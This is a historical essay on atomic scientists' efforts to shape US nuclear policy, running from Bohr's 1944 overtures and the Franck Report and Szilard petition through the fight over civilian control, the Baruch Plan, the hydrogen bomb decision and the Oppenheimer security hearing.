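Felix Frankfurter, a US Supreme Court justice, described Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt early in 1944, and the president sent Bohr back to London with encouragement. Bohr met Churchill on May 16, but Churchill bickered with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr could hardly speak. Cherwell was the same Frederick Lindemann to whom Szilard had proposed secrecy in 1935. Six days later Bohr (1944) tried to repair the damage in *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, assuring the prime minister that responsibility rested with statesmen alone. He also pointed out that the bomb was taking much less effort than anyone had anticipated and that the work kept revealing easier methods, which mattered if other countries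 were going to compete. Oppenheimer knew of no reply to the letter.

Roosevelt gave Bohr a long and friendly hearing on August 26. Bohr then sent him a supplementary note suggesting that scientists of different nations, who had known and trusted one another before the war, might help prepare the ground. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) reports that this suggestion particularly angered Churchill, who feared that Bohr would leak secrets to the Soviet Union. Churchill told his adviser that Bohr should be locked up, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes."

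Roosevelt and Churchill met that September at Hyde Park, the president's home. Their joint memorandum, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" about the atomic project, which the British code-named "Tube Alloys." The two men agreed that the bomb might perhaps be used against Japan "after mature consideration." They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians." The text that the US State Department later printed, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, replaces the order about Bohr with a row of dots.

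Oppenheimer pointed out that the two leaders had rejected something Bohr never proposed. Bohr wanted a private approach to Stalin, with a public explanation only if that succeeded. Vannevar Bush, the head of American military research, came to believe that Bohr wanted nearly the opposite. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records a White House meeting three days after Hyde Park at which Cherwell described his dealings with Bohr. Bush left thinking that Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, the use of the bomb as a threat against Germany, and a peace that Britain and America would keep through joint control.

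At the same meeting Roosevelt asked how much Bohr had been told about the project, whether he was trusted, and how Frankfurter had learned of it. Bohr's unofficial route had given him access to Roosevelt, but it also made him look like a security risk. He had Soviet contacts too. The physicist Pyotr Kapitza had invited him to Russia by letter, and Bohr had politely declined. Bush and Cherwell defended him, but the suspicion ended his communication with the president, and he never got the interview he wanted with Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. The Soviet government already had better sources. Stalin had started a bomb program in 1943 on the basis of intelligence, and Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, later confessed to passing on the design of the Nagasaki bomb.

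It is hard to say whether Bohr's plan could have worked. He knew that Stalin's government was not inclined to openness, and he was counting on the offer itself to change Soviet policy. But some senior officials shared his worry. Bush thought that too close a partnership with Britain, without regard to the rest of the world, might lead to a very undesirable relationship with Russia. He did not say this to Roosevelt that day because Cherwell was in the room.

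### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Most of the refugee physicists had joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944, American intelligence had concluded that Germany had never had a serious weapons project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had helped start the British program before moving to Los Alamos, then decided to leave. He recalled General Groves saying at a Los Alamos dinner party that the purpose of the American project was now to "subdue" the Soviet Union. Von Hippel describes Rotblat as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

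Rotblat later became the first secretary general of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. His departure from Los Alamos had no visible effect on the bomb project. The laboratory was racing to finish, and few people there asked whether they should go on. Richard Feynman, one of the younger physicists, said near the end of his life that he had forgotten to think about why he had joined. In Chicago, the Met Lab had solved most of its main problems, so its scientists had more time to think about what would happen after the war.

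### The Franck Report

In the spring of 1945, after Roosevelt's death, Stimson set up the Interim Committee to recommend how the United States should use atomic weapons in the war and what its policy should be afterwards. *The Manhattan Project* lists Bush, his colleague James Conant, and James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, among the committee's members. A Scientific Panel of four advised the committee: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley, and Arthur Compton, the director of the Met Lab.

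On June 1 the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. It wanted the target to be a military installation or war plant "surrounded by or adjacent to homes" (quoted in JF Ptak Science Books, 2008). According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), Compton reported these findings in Chicago, and soon afterwards a group at the Met Lab began its own study of the question.

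James Franck, the committee's chairman, was a German refugee who had worked on poison gas in the First World War. The other members were Szilard, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, J. C. Stearns and Eugene Rabinowitch, who did most of the writing. They finished their report on June 11. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) began by writing that they did not presume to speak with authority on policy, but that they were a small group who knew of a grave danger while the rest of mankind did not.

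They first argued that the United States could not be safe without an international agreement. Secrecy would protect it for a few years at most, because British scientists knew almost everything, French scientists could catch up quickly, and Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940. The United States could not control the supply of uranium either, since a country as large as the Soviet Union would surely find some. American industry could build more and better bombs than anyone else, but a larger stockpile would not prevent a surprise attack, because an enemy could hide bombs in American cities in advance and set them off together. Without an agreement, they could see no protection except scattering the country's industry and people so widely that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. They knew this was drastic and included it to show what would be necessary if countries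 failed to agree.

The Franck Report estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. This was roughly right, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The report was too cautious about the bomb's power, predicting one equal to 20,000 tons of TNT within ten years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki two months after the report was about that powerful.

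The committee thought that every great power had reason to want an agreement, and that only a lack of trust prevented one. It argued that a surprise attack would destroy trust, because other countries would not believe that a nation that had secretly built the bomb and used it without warning really wanted to abolish it. Franck and colleagues therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of all the United Nations, so that America could show that it had the weapon and had chosen not to use it. If Japan later ignored an ultimatum, the United States might still use the bomb, provided that the United Nations and American public opinion approved.

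They also argued that if international control was out of reach, the United States should avoid even a demonstration, because the arms race would start no later than the morning after. It would do better to keep quiet and build up its lead while other countries could only guess. But they admitted that waiting might be a mistake if Congress would not pay for further work without seeing a result, or if enough information leaked to start the race anyway.

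Surprise use was therefore the wrong choice whether or not control was possible. The argument was weaker on the war itself. Franck and colleagues doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will, because ordinary air raids had already burned its major cities, and they argued that the long-term loss might outweigh the American lives saved. But they did not estimate how many lives would be lost in a longer war. A reader who thought the bomb would end the war within days could accept everything they wrote about the arms race and still disagree with their conclusion.

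The scientists acknowledged a gap in their plan for control. Rationing uranium ore would be simple, but it would also rule out nuclear power. Accounting for every pound of uranium would allow power stations, but it would require more trust between governments, and a country that broke the agreement could quickly turn its stock into bombs.

An Army censor later inked over parts of every copy, including one whole sentence after the passage on Germany. He also changed "million" to "thousand" where the scientists had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket.

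### The question put to the Scientific Panel

Franck took the report to Washington to give it to Stimson, but officials told him, falsely, that Stimson was away. Compton left it for Stimson on June 12 with a critical covering note. According to MR Online, Stimson then turned to the Scientific Panel. Von Hippel writes that the panel was asked whether any demonstration could be as effective as bombing Japanese cities in convincing Japan to surrender.

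The Franck committee had proposed a demonstration mainly so that other countries, above all the Soviet Union, would trust the United States in later negotiations. An explosion on an empty island might serve that purpose even if it did nothing to make Japan surrender. But the panel was not asked how the Soviet Union would react.

The panel answered on June 16, in two pages signed by Oppenheimer. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported that supporters of a demonstration feared for America's position in future negotiations. Others stressed the chance to save American lives and believed that military use would improve international prospects, because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The panel leaned towards this second view. It said it could propose no demonstration likely to end the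 war, but did not explain why one would fail, and it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

In their last paragraph, the four men claimed no special competence in the political, social and military problems of atomic power, although they had just given advice on all three.

The panel had also made a recommendation closer to Bohr's. Before using the bomb, the United States should tell Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, that it had made considerable progress on atomic weapons, and should invite suggestions for cooperation. Oppenheimer recalled that the Interim Committee accepted this on June 21 and planned to open the discussion with Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July. But Byrnes opposed talking to the Soviets, Churchill was against saying anything, and Stimson lost his nerve when he saw the Red Army. President Harry Truman eventually walked over to Stalin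 without his interpreter and remarked that the United States had a new and quite powerful weapon. Oppenheimer thought that this "was carrying casualness rather far." By Truman's account, Stalin wished him luck with the weapon.

### The Szilard petition

That spring, Szilard had privately taken a memorandum to Byrnes, who refused to pass it on to Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). When the Army suddenly stopped telephone calls from Chicago to Los Alamos, Szilard guessed that a test was near. He recalled that he no longer expected to dissuade the government, but he wanted scientists to go on record against bombing Japanese cities.

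Szilard gave the same reason in his covering letter to colleagues at Los Alamos and at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). He wrote that a clear moral stand mattered however small the chance of changing events. Many Americans, he argued, blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though protest would have put their lives at risk. He said the scientists risked only the displeasure of some of the people in charge.

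In the first draft of his petition, dated July 3, Szilard asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war" (*Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, 1945). He described them as mainly a means for the "ruthless annihilation of cities," and he compared the American air raids on Japan with the German raids on England that the American public had condemned. He wrote that the United States might need to re-examine its position if Japan learned the peace terms and still refused to surrender. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed this draft, but Szilard rewrote it to win wider support.

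The final text, dated July 17, is more moderate. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) dropped the passages on ruthlessness and the air raids. He argued instead that America's lead obliged it to show restraint, and that violating this obligation would make the new forces harder to control later. This argument was closer to the Franck committee's. He also changed the petition's request.

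| | Draft of July 3 | Final text of July 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the president | Rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war | Rule them out unless Japan knows the detailed peace terms and has refused to surrender |
| If Japan refuses | The United States might have to re-examine its position | The president decides, weighing the petition's arguments and his other moral responsibilities |
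| Signatures at the Met Lab | 59 | 70, counting Szilard |

Gene Dannen, Szilard's biographer, lists 70 signers of the petition, while another archive's heading gives 68 members of the laboratory. Twenty of the people on Dannen's list were research assistants or junior scientists. Senior scientists also signed, including Eugene Wigner and the director of the biology division, but Szilard and Nickson were the only members of the Franck committee who did.

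The petition spread quickly at Oak Ridge until the Army stopped it. Officers objected that it implied the project had a usable weapon, which was a secret. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History estimates that between 65 and 150 people signed one draft or another at Chicago and Oak Ridge. Army rules had already limited the number of possible signers by keeping many employees from knowing that they were working on a bomb.

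Nobody circulated Szilard's petition at Los Alamos. Edward Teller had meant to, but he first consulted Oppenheimer, who persuaded him that scientists had no business applying political pressure and knew too little about politics. Long afterwards, Teller told an interviewer that he was ashamed of giving in. This version of the conversation comes only from Teller, who had reason to shift responsibility to Oppenheimer. If it is accurate, Oppenheimer was discouraging colleagues from giving political advice within weeks of signing the panel's own political advice.

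Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, Compton to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and Nichols to Groves, who did not send it to Stimson's office until August. Stimson's assistant marked it secret and filed it. The museum concludes that neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6. The surviving copy is in a file of Manhattan Project records with other papers from Stimson's office, which fits that account.

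Groves was meanwhile looking for a way to punish Szilard, the petition's author. In *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, written the same day as Szilard's covering letter, Groves (1945) asked Cherwell about a meeting with Szilard. He had therefore begun looking before the war ended, though the museum places this afterward. Nothing came of the search. Someone later drew up two lists of the signers, "Important" and "Not Important," with the dates when many of them had left the project. Dannen infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, though the lists do not state their purpose.

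### The Met Lab poll

While the petition was going round, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who by then ran the Met Lab, to find out what the scientists thought. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) describes how he gave copies of the question to eight section chiefs, who showed it to some of their staff one at a time. Each person put the number of his choice in an envelope. Daniels then collected and destroyed the copies of the question. They voted on about July 18, two days after the first test explosion in New Mexico. Daniels received 150 ballots, from roughly two thirds of the academic staff in the groups he polled.

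Voters were asked which procedure came closest to their choice for using any new weapons in the war against Japan, according to the question as reprinted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists We Might Not Need to Observe*.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way militarily "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender at minimum human cost" to American forces | 23 | 15% |
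| 2. "Give a military demonstration in Japan," then a renewed opportunity to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give "an experimental demonstration in this country, with representatives of Japan present," then a new opportunity to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. "Withhold military use of the weapons," but demonstrate their effectiveness in a public experiment | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep all development of the weapons as secret as possible, and "refrain from using them in this war" | 3 | 2% |

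Opponents of a surprise attack could cite the 83 percent who wanted a demonstration first (options 2, 3 and 4), while supporters of using the bomb could cite the 87 percent who accepted full use if Japan did not surrender (options 1, 2 and 3). The other 13 percent chose an option that ruled out military use altogether.

The poll is hard to interpret mainly because option 2, the most popular, was ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing an isolated base and then giving Japan time to respond. It could also mean bombing a city with a garrison and then demanding surrender, and an official could have described Hiroshima in those terms. Daniels did not record what voters took it to mean. No option included the petition's condition that America first publish its peace terms, or mentioned the Soviet Union or international control. The scientists had to decide in private from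 a short text, so the poll is better evidence of their initial preferences than of what they would have recommended after a debate. The public did not see the results until the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed them in February 1948.

### Why the attempts failed

All these efforts in Chicago came late. The Franck committee finished its report ten days after the Interim Committee had reached its conclusion, and Szilard dated the final petition 20 days before Hiroshima. An earlier start might have given the Chicago scientists more time to find allies, but Bohr had started early in 1944, when there was no bomb and no date for using one, and he got no further.

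The Army's control of the official route explains the petition's failure better than it explains the failure of the other attempts. Groves was responsible for delivering the bomb, and he also controlled how objections to using it could reach the president. He could stop the petition by delaying it. Going around him could backfire, as it did for Bohr at Hyde Park and for Szilard at his meeting with Byrnes. The Franck Report, however, reached the Scientific Panel, where other scientists decided against it.

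The division among scientists was therefore more important than the Chicago debate alone suggests. Four eminent physicists, including the director of the laboratory where the dissent had begun, told Stimson that they saw no alternative to military use, so he did not have to choose between scientific and military advice. If the panel had backed a demonstration, the committee would at least have had to overrule its own advisers to recommend an attack. But the panel was answering a question about Japan's surrender, and the Franck Report had offered little evidence that a demonstration would bring it about.

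The project's momentum also worked against the critics. Franck and his colleagues expected officials to argue that Congress and the public would want a return on the money spent. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, thought the petition was a good idea but believed that the military had decided long before to use the bomb "no matter what."

The historians Barton Bernstein and Alex Wellerstein go further and question whether there was a decision for the scientists to change. Both argue that it is misleading to picture Truman weighing whether to drop the bomb. Officials under Roosevelt had built the bomb assuming they would use it if it was ready in time, and Truman inherited both the weapon and the assumption. Groves later described Truman's part as a decision not to interfere with existing plans. If Bernstein and Wellerstein are right, better arguments or a faster courier would have made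 little difference, because the men in charge did not think they were facing a choice.

The documents suggest that officials largely took it for granted that they would use the bomb, but had not settled everything about the warning, the diplomacy and the terms of surrender. At Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed only that the bomb "might perhaps" be used, after mature consideration. In June 1945 the Interim Committee took the idea of a demonstration seriously enough to ask the panel about it. It also changed its plans for Potsdam on the panel's advice, though little came of the change. Szilard's July 3 draft asked Truman to give up the use of the bomb that his officials took for granted. The final petition demanded that Japan first learn the terms of surrender, and officials might still have changed their position on that, but by then Groves had the petition.

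## Atomic scientists win civilian control and lose their place in policy, 1945 to 1954

Once Hiroshima had made the bomb public, the scientists who had built it could argue about it outside official channels. Many joined the atomic scientists' movement, a campaign for civilian and international control of atomic energy. Within a year they helped defeat a bill that the War Department had written and the president had endorsed. But afterwards their plan for international control failed, Truman rejected their advice on the hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance.

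### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

In the autumn of 1945 Congress had to decide who would run atomic research in peacetime. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored a bill that the War Department had drafted with the Interim Committee. It would have given a new commission custody of all fissionable material, plants, patents and technical information. Civilians would normally fill the commission's two most powerful posts, but the president could appoint military officers to them if he declared a security threat. Anyone who broke the secrecy rules could be fined $100,000 and imprisoned. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives the maximum prison term as five years, while *The Manhattan Project* gives it as ten.

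Truman asked Congress on October 3 to support the bill, and May allowed one day of hearings, at which Groves and Bush spoke in favor. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, three of the four physicists on the wartime Scientific Panel, signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill quickly.

Many of their younger colleagues were appalled. Scientists at the Met Lab, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and the wartime radar laboratory at MIT had already formed associations to explain atomic energy to the public. They feared that the bill would put even university research under military secrecy, and they sent representatives to Washington. The historian Jessica Wang counted some thirty scientists who went there between October and December, a figure quoted in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to govern nuclear weapons. In November the site associations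 founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary and soon became the Federation of American Scientists.

Members of Congress and journalists were eager to meet these scientists. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations (a labor federation) supported them. May gave way and held a second day of hearings on October 18. Szilard testified, as did Herbert Anderson, whom Szilard had persuaded to hold back his thesis in 1940. They warned that such strict rules would keep young people out of the field. The Chicago and Oak Ridge associations added that nobody could hold the commission to account, because its security rules might hide whatever critics wanted to challenge.

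Time's *The Guilty Men* reported that protests from scientists flooded May's committee, which began to rewrite the bill. Some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security regulations to force a showdown. Senator Arthur Vandenberg delayed the bill in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support before the end of November, according to the American Physical Society. Brien McMahon, a new senator from Connecticut, took charge of a special committee on atomic energy. Its members spent much of November and December learning physics, with the physicist Edward Condon as their adviser. On December 20 McMahon introduced a bill for a civilian commission.

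The scientists seem to have had real influence, since Truman signed a different law from the one he had asked for, and they had campaigned for the change. But other people's disputes with the War Department also helped them. The department had not cleared its bill with the Bureau of the Budget or other agencies, and Truman's adviser John Snyder told him that it neglected peaceful research. Vandenberg wanted a joint congressional committee to handle the subject. The scientists gave these critics arguments and public support, but that might not have been enough if the administration had been united.

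### What the Atomic Energy Act gave and took away

McMahon's bill nearly failed. In February 1946 newspapers reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and public opinion moved towards military control. Zaidi and Dafoe think Groves may have been the confidential source, though the story may also have come from the FBI or the Justice Department. The Senate changed the bill's provisions on secrecy and added a committee of Army and Navy representatives to advise the commission.

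Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. On January 1, 1947, the five civilian members of the Atomic Energy Commission took over the Army's plants, laboratories and bombs. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, the government's electric power agency in the South. Only one of the five, Robert Bacher, was a physicist. The president could order the commission to hand over weapons to the armed forces, but the Army no longer decided what scientists could work on.

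The Act also created a legal category called restricted data. It covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the government had declassified it. The most serious offenses carried the death penalty. The National WWII Museum credits the scientists with relaxing the restrictions on sharing nuclear discoveries. This may be true compared with wartime rules or the May-Johnson bill, but journals in 1940 had censored papers with their authors' consent, whereas the Act made a whole field of knowledge secret by default until an official released it. Congress did not make clear whether a private citizen's own ideas counted as restricted data.

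### "No secret to be kept"

The Federation's founders thought this kind of secrecy was futile. They said there was "no secret to be kept," because Soviet scientists could discover the same facts of nature as American ones. According to *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012), they also argued that secrecy might slow a rival slightly but would slow American research too, because that research depended on open discussion.

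This was nearly the opposite of Szilard's position in 1939, but the circumstances had changed. Before the war, even a short delay in Germany's fission research might have mattered. By August 1945 the United States had shown everyone that a bomb would work, and Smyth's official account had described several ways of making the material for one. A few more years of secrecy would help only if the government used them to reach an agreement, and the scientists feared that believing the secret would last would make the government less willing to try.

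Nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to prove the point. They had worked on radar during the war and knew no bomb secrets. In the fall of 1945 they read Smyth's account and the prewar journals, gave one another seminars, and wrote up their notes as a book. One chapter explained that a bomb could work by implosion, squeezing a core from all sides until it is dense enough for a runaway reaction. They did not know that the Nagasaki bomb worked this way, or that the word "implosion" was secret.

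They sent the manuscript to the War Department for an opinion, expecting approval. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, recommended making no comment, because any precise request for cuts would reveal what was secret. Groves insisted that they remove the section on bomb design. One of his officers accused the group of having seen classified reports, since the manuscript used the word "implosion." William Stephens, who had led the group, answered that the word was in Webster's dictionary, but the group agreed to remove the section.

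In 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission inherited the case and worried about the 30 or 40 copies of the original text already in circulation. An FBI agent asked Stephens to write down from memory who had them. The book came out in late 1948, without the design section, and hardly anyone noticed it.

The Pennsylvania group had shown that outsiders could work out the principle of the Nagasaki bomb, though not how to build one. Practical details did help the Soviet Union, whose secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation of Smyth's account. The first edition mentioned unexpected poisoning, a buildup of neutron-absorbing fission products, in the reactors at Hanford, the Army's plutonium plant. Groves removed the passage from the second edition, and Soviet readers found it by comparing the two. Szilard himself complained that Smyth's account gave away too much, which was hard to reconcile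 with his side's slogan. Zaidi and Dafoe think that he and others said this to discredit the Army's management.

The scientists correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would have a bomb within a few years, while Groves usually said it would take twenty. But the scientists changed few minds. In surveys in September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent thought other countries would soon have one.

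### The plan for international control

The movement's larger aim was an agreement with the Soviet Union. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the next month Secretary of State Byrnes asked a committee led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare the American position. The committee assigned the drafting to a board of consultants that included Lilienthal and Oppenheimer. Groves tried to have his own technical advisers appointed instead. Most of the consultants knew little about atomic energy, so Oppenheimer taught them the physics and then wrote much of the plan.

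The consultants finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in March 1946. Its premise was that inspection alone would not work. A uranium mine or a reactor looks much the same whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what the owner intended. The consultants therefore proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own every uranium mine and run every dangerous plant in the world. A country would commit a violation simply by opening such a plant of its own. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would be left far ahead if the system collapsed.

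This addressed a problem the Franck Report had left open, how to allow nuclear power without making bombs easy to build. The consultants hoped to supply power stations with "denatured" fuel, which they thought another isotope could make useless for bombs. They admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse the process. Other scientists and Groves soon attacked the idea as impractical, and later experience proved them right.

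Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal at the UN. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. He brought in friends who knew little about atomic energy, and he made several changes to the plan. Five days after he presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a rival plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report (March 1946) | Baruch Plan (June 14, 1946) | Gromyko Plan (June 19, 1946) |
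|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The UN authority owns and runs them | Mostly private industry | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Phased handover, with their final fate left open | The US gives up little in the early stages | Destruction within three months |
| Violations | Plants spread among countries limit what anyone gains | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment" | Each country punishes offenders under its own law |
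| Security Council veto | Not a central issue | None on atomic matters | Applies to all atomic matters |

Baruch also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the state of its research and the size of its uranium deposits. He said the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. He also thought Baruch's fight over the veto was pointless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, even by going to war, regardless of any veto.

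In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The 2025 review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites the conclusion that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

Baruch's changes gave Stalin good reasons to refuse, but he would probably have refused the original plan too. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined," meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. After Hiroshima, Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Many American officials thought they would keep their monopoly for years and saw little to gain by giving it up. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Inspectors would also have learned things useful to an enemy,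 so under any draft, inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like a threat to the Soviets.

The scientists also made mistakes. They relied on denaturing and had no response ready when Truman appointed Baruch. The historian Barton Bernstein found that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy into the domestic law than into studying their country's plans for international control. But Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement without very different political conditions, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the Soviet Union being content with a junior role. They warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. This evidence suggests that the scientists were responsible for little of the failure. They had more influence than Bohr ever did, turning a radical idea into the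 basis of official US policy within a year of Hiroshima, but they could not keep control of it.

Afterwards the scientists disagreed about whether to keep seeking an agreement. Oppenheimer lost hope of reaching one with the Soviet Union, and in 1947 he asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks. As late as November 1949, the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) printed a draft by members who thought that the Acheson-Lilienthal proposals were still sound and that the United States was wrong to present its plan as a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

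### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the United States had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb. Some physicists and officials wanted to respond with this weapon, which they called the Super. Existing bombs relied on fission, but the Super would get most of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Its main fuel would be deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen found in heavy water. Only an atomic bomb could make deuterium hot enough to fuse, and igniting it would probably also require tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that ignites more easily.

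The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort. Oppenheimer chaired the committee of nine scientists and engineers. Eight of them met on October 29 and 30, while the ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported to Lilienthal that no member was willing to endorse a high-priority program.

The members wanted the commission to study building more plants for bomb material and to work harder on battlefield weapons. They also favored boosters, atomic bombs that use some tritium. They thought an imaginative effort had a better than even chance of producing a Super within five years, but only a full test could show whether a design worked. Once one did, designers could keep increasing its power by adding cheap deuterium, limited only by the difficulty of delivering the bomb.

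The committee wrote that a Super would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs and damage 20 to 100 times the area. These figures fit a standard rule for explosions. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its energy, so the area grows with the energy to the power of two thirds:

- 100 times the energy gives 100^(2/3), or about 22 times the area.
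- 1,000 times the energy gives 1,000^(2/3), or 100 times the area.

One Super at the top of the range would therefore devastate as much ground as 100 separate atomic bombs, although it would release the energy of 1,000. This supports the committee's doubt that the Super would do more damage per dollar. Few military targets cover hundreds of square miles, so the extra power would be useful mainly against large cities.

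All eight hoped that nobody would develop the weapon, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Oppenheimer, James Conant and four others signed a majority annex calling for an unconditional commitment not to develop it. They wrote that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and that "a super bomb should never be produced." They argued that an American program would not deter the Soviet Union from starting its own, and that if the Soviets used a Super, the United States could do comparable damage with its stock of atomic bombs. They also thought that by holding back, the United States might set an example and put some limit on total war.

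Fermi and Isidor Rabi used even stronger moral language in their minority annex, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light." But their proposal depended on other countries. They wanted the president to declare it wrong to begin such a program and to invite other nations to pledge not to begin one. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test the weapon and others would very probably detect the test. No country would have to open its laboratories to a rival, which was the problem that had defeated the Baruch Plan. But a country could still do secret research up to the point of a test and then race ahead.

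### Truman decides to go ahead

Edward Teller had wanted to build the Super since the war. In October 1945 he had told Fermi that if the weapon was possible, they could not prevent it and could only delay it by some years. After the Soviet test, he and Lawrence lobbied for a full program. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued for the same program within the Commission and wrote directly to Truman. They mainly argued that the Soviet Union might build the weapon whatever the United States did, and that being second would be disastrous. McMahon, who had written the law the scientists wanted, now chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy and pressed for the bomb.

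The commissioners voted three to two against a crash program. Truman then referred the matter to Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and Acheson, who had become secretary of state. Lilienthal had serious doubts, but the three recommended going ahead. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that he had directed the commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. His main concern had been whether the Soviets could make one.

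The advisory committee had access and the support of most of the commission, but it did not change the decision. It had asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement, but the debate took place almost entirely in secret, so the groups that had rallied against the May-Johnson bill could not take part. Most of the committee's report remained classified until 1974.

Some of the committee's judgments held up better than others. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, three years after the report, using a new design that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found in 1951. The Soviet Union tested a comparable weapon in November 1955, six years after the report. The committee had said it was by no means certain that the Soviets would have one within a decade. Soviet physicists had begun their own work before Truman's announcement, and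 one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. His account counts against the majority's hope of leading by example. It is weaker evidence against Fermi and Rabi's proposal for a pledge binding both sides, which the United States never put to Stalin.

### Surveillance and the Oppenheimer hearing

Officials distrusted the movement before the hydrogen bomb debate became public. In March 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee called Condon, the physicist who had advised McMahon, "one of the weakest links" in atomic security. Szilard had published an open letter to Stalin proposing international control, and that year the Justice Department considered prosecuting him under a law against private negotiation with foreign governments. Robert Vought, who had helped with the Pennsylvania book as a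 graduate student, had to defend his part in it at a security clearance hearing. Stephens testified for him and said the matter was a fuss over something trivial.

Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying in January 1950, just before Truman's announcement. Officials had been looking for someone who had given the bomb to the Soviets, while scientists insisted that its main secret had been out since Hiroshima. The confession showed that there had been a real spy at Los Alamos. Von Hippel writes that nuclear scientists who wanted arms control agreements then came under heavy surveillance. The FBI's files on the Federation grew, and the organization declined until new leadership revived it in 1970. The FBI also began investigating Einstein, and its file on him eventually ran to more than 1,500 pages.

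In November 1953 William Borden, formerly the senior staff member of McMahon's congressional committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Dwight Eisenhower ordered Oppenheimer cut off from secrets, and Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had his clearance suspended. Oppenheimer could have resigned as a consultant but chose to contest the charges before a three-man board, which sat in April and May 1954.

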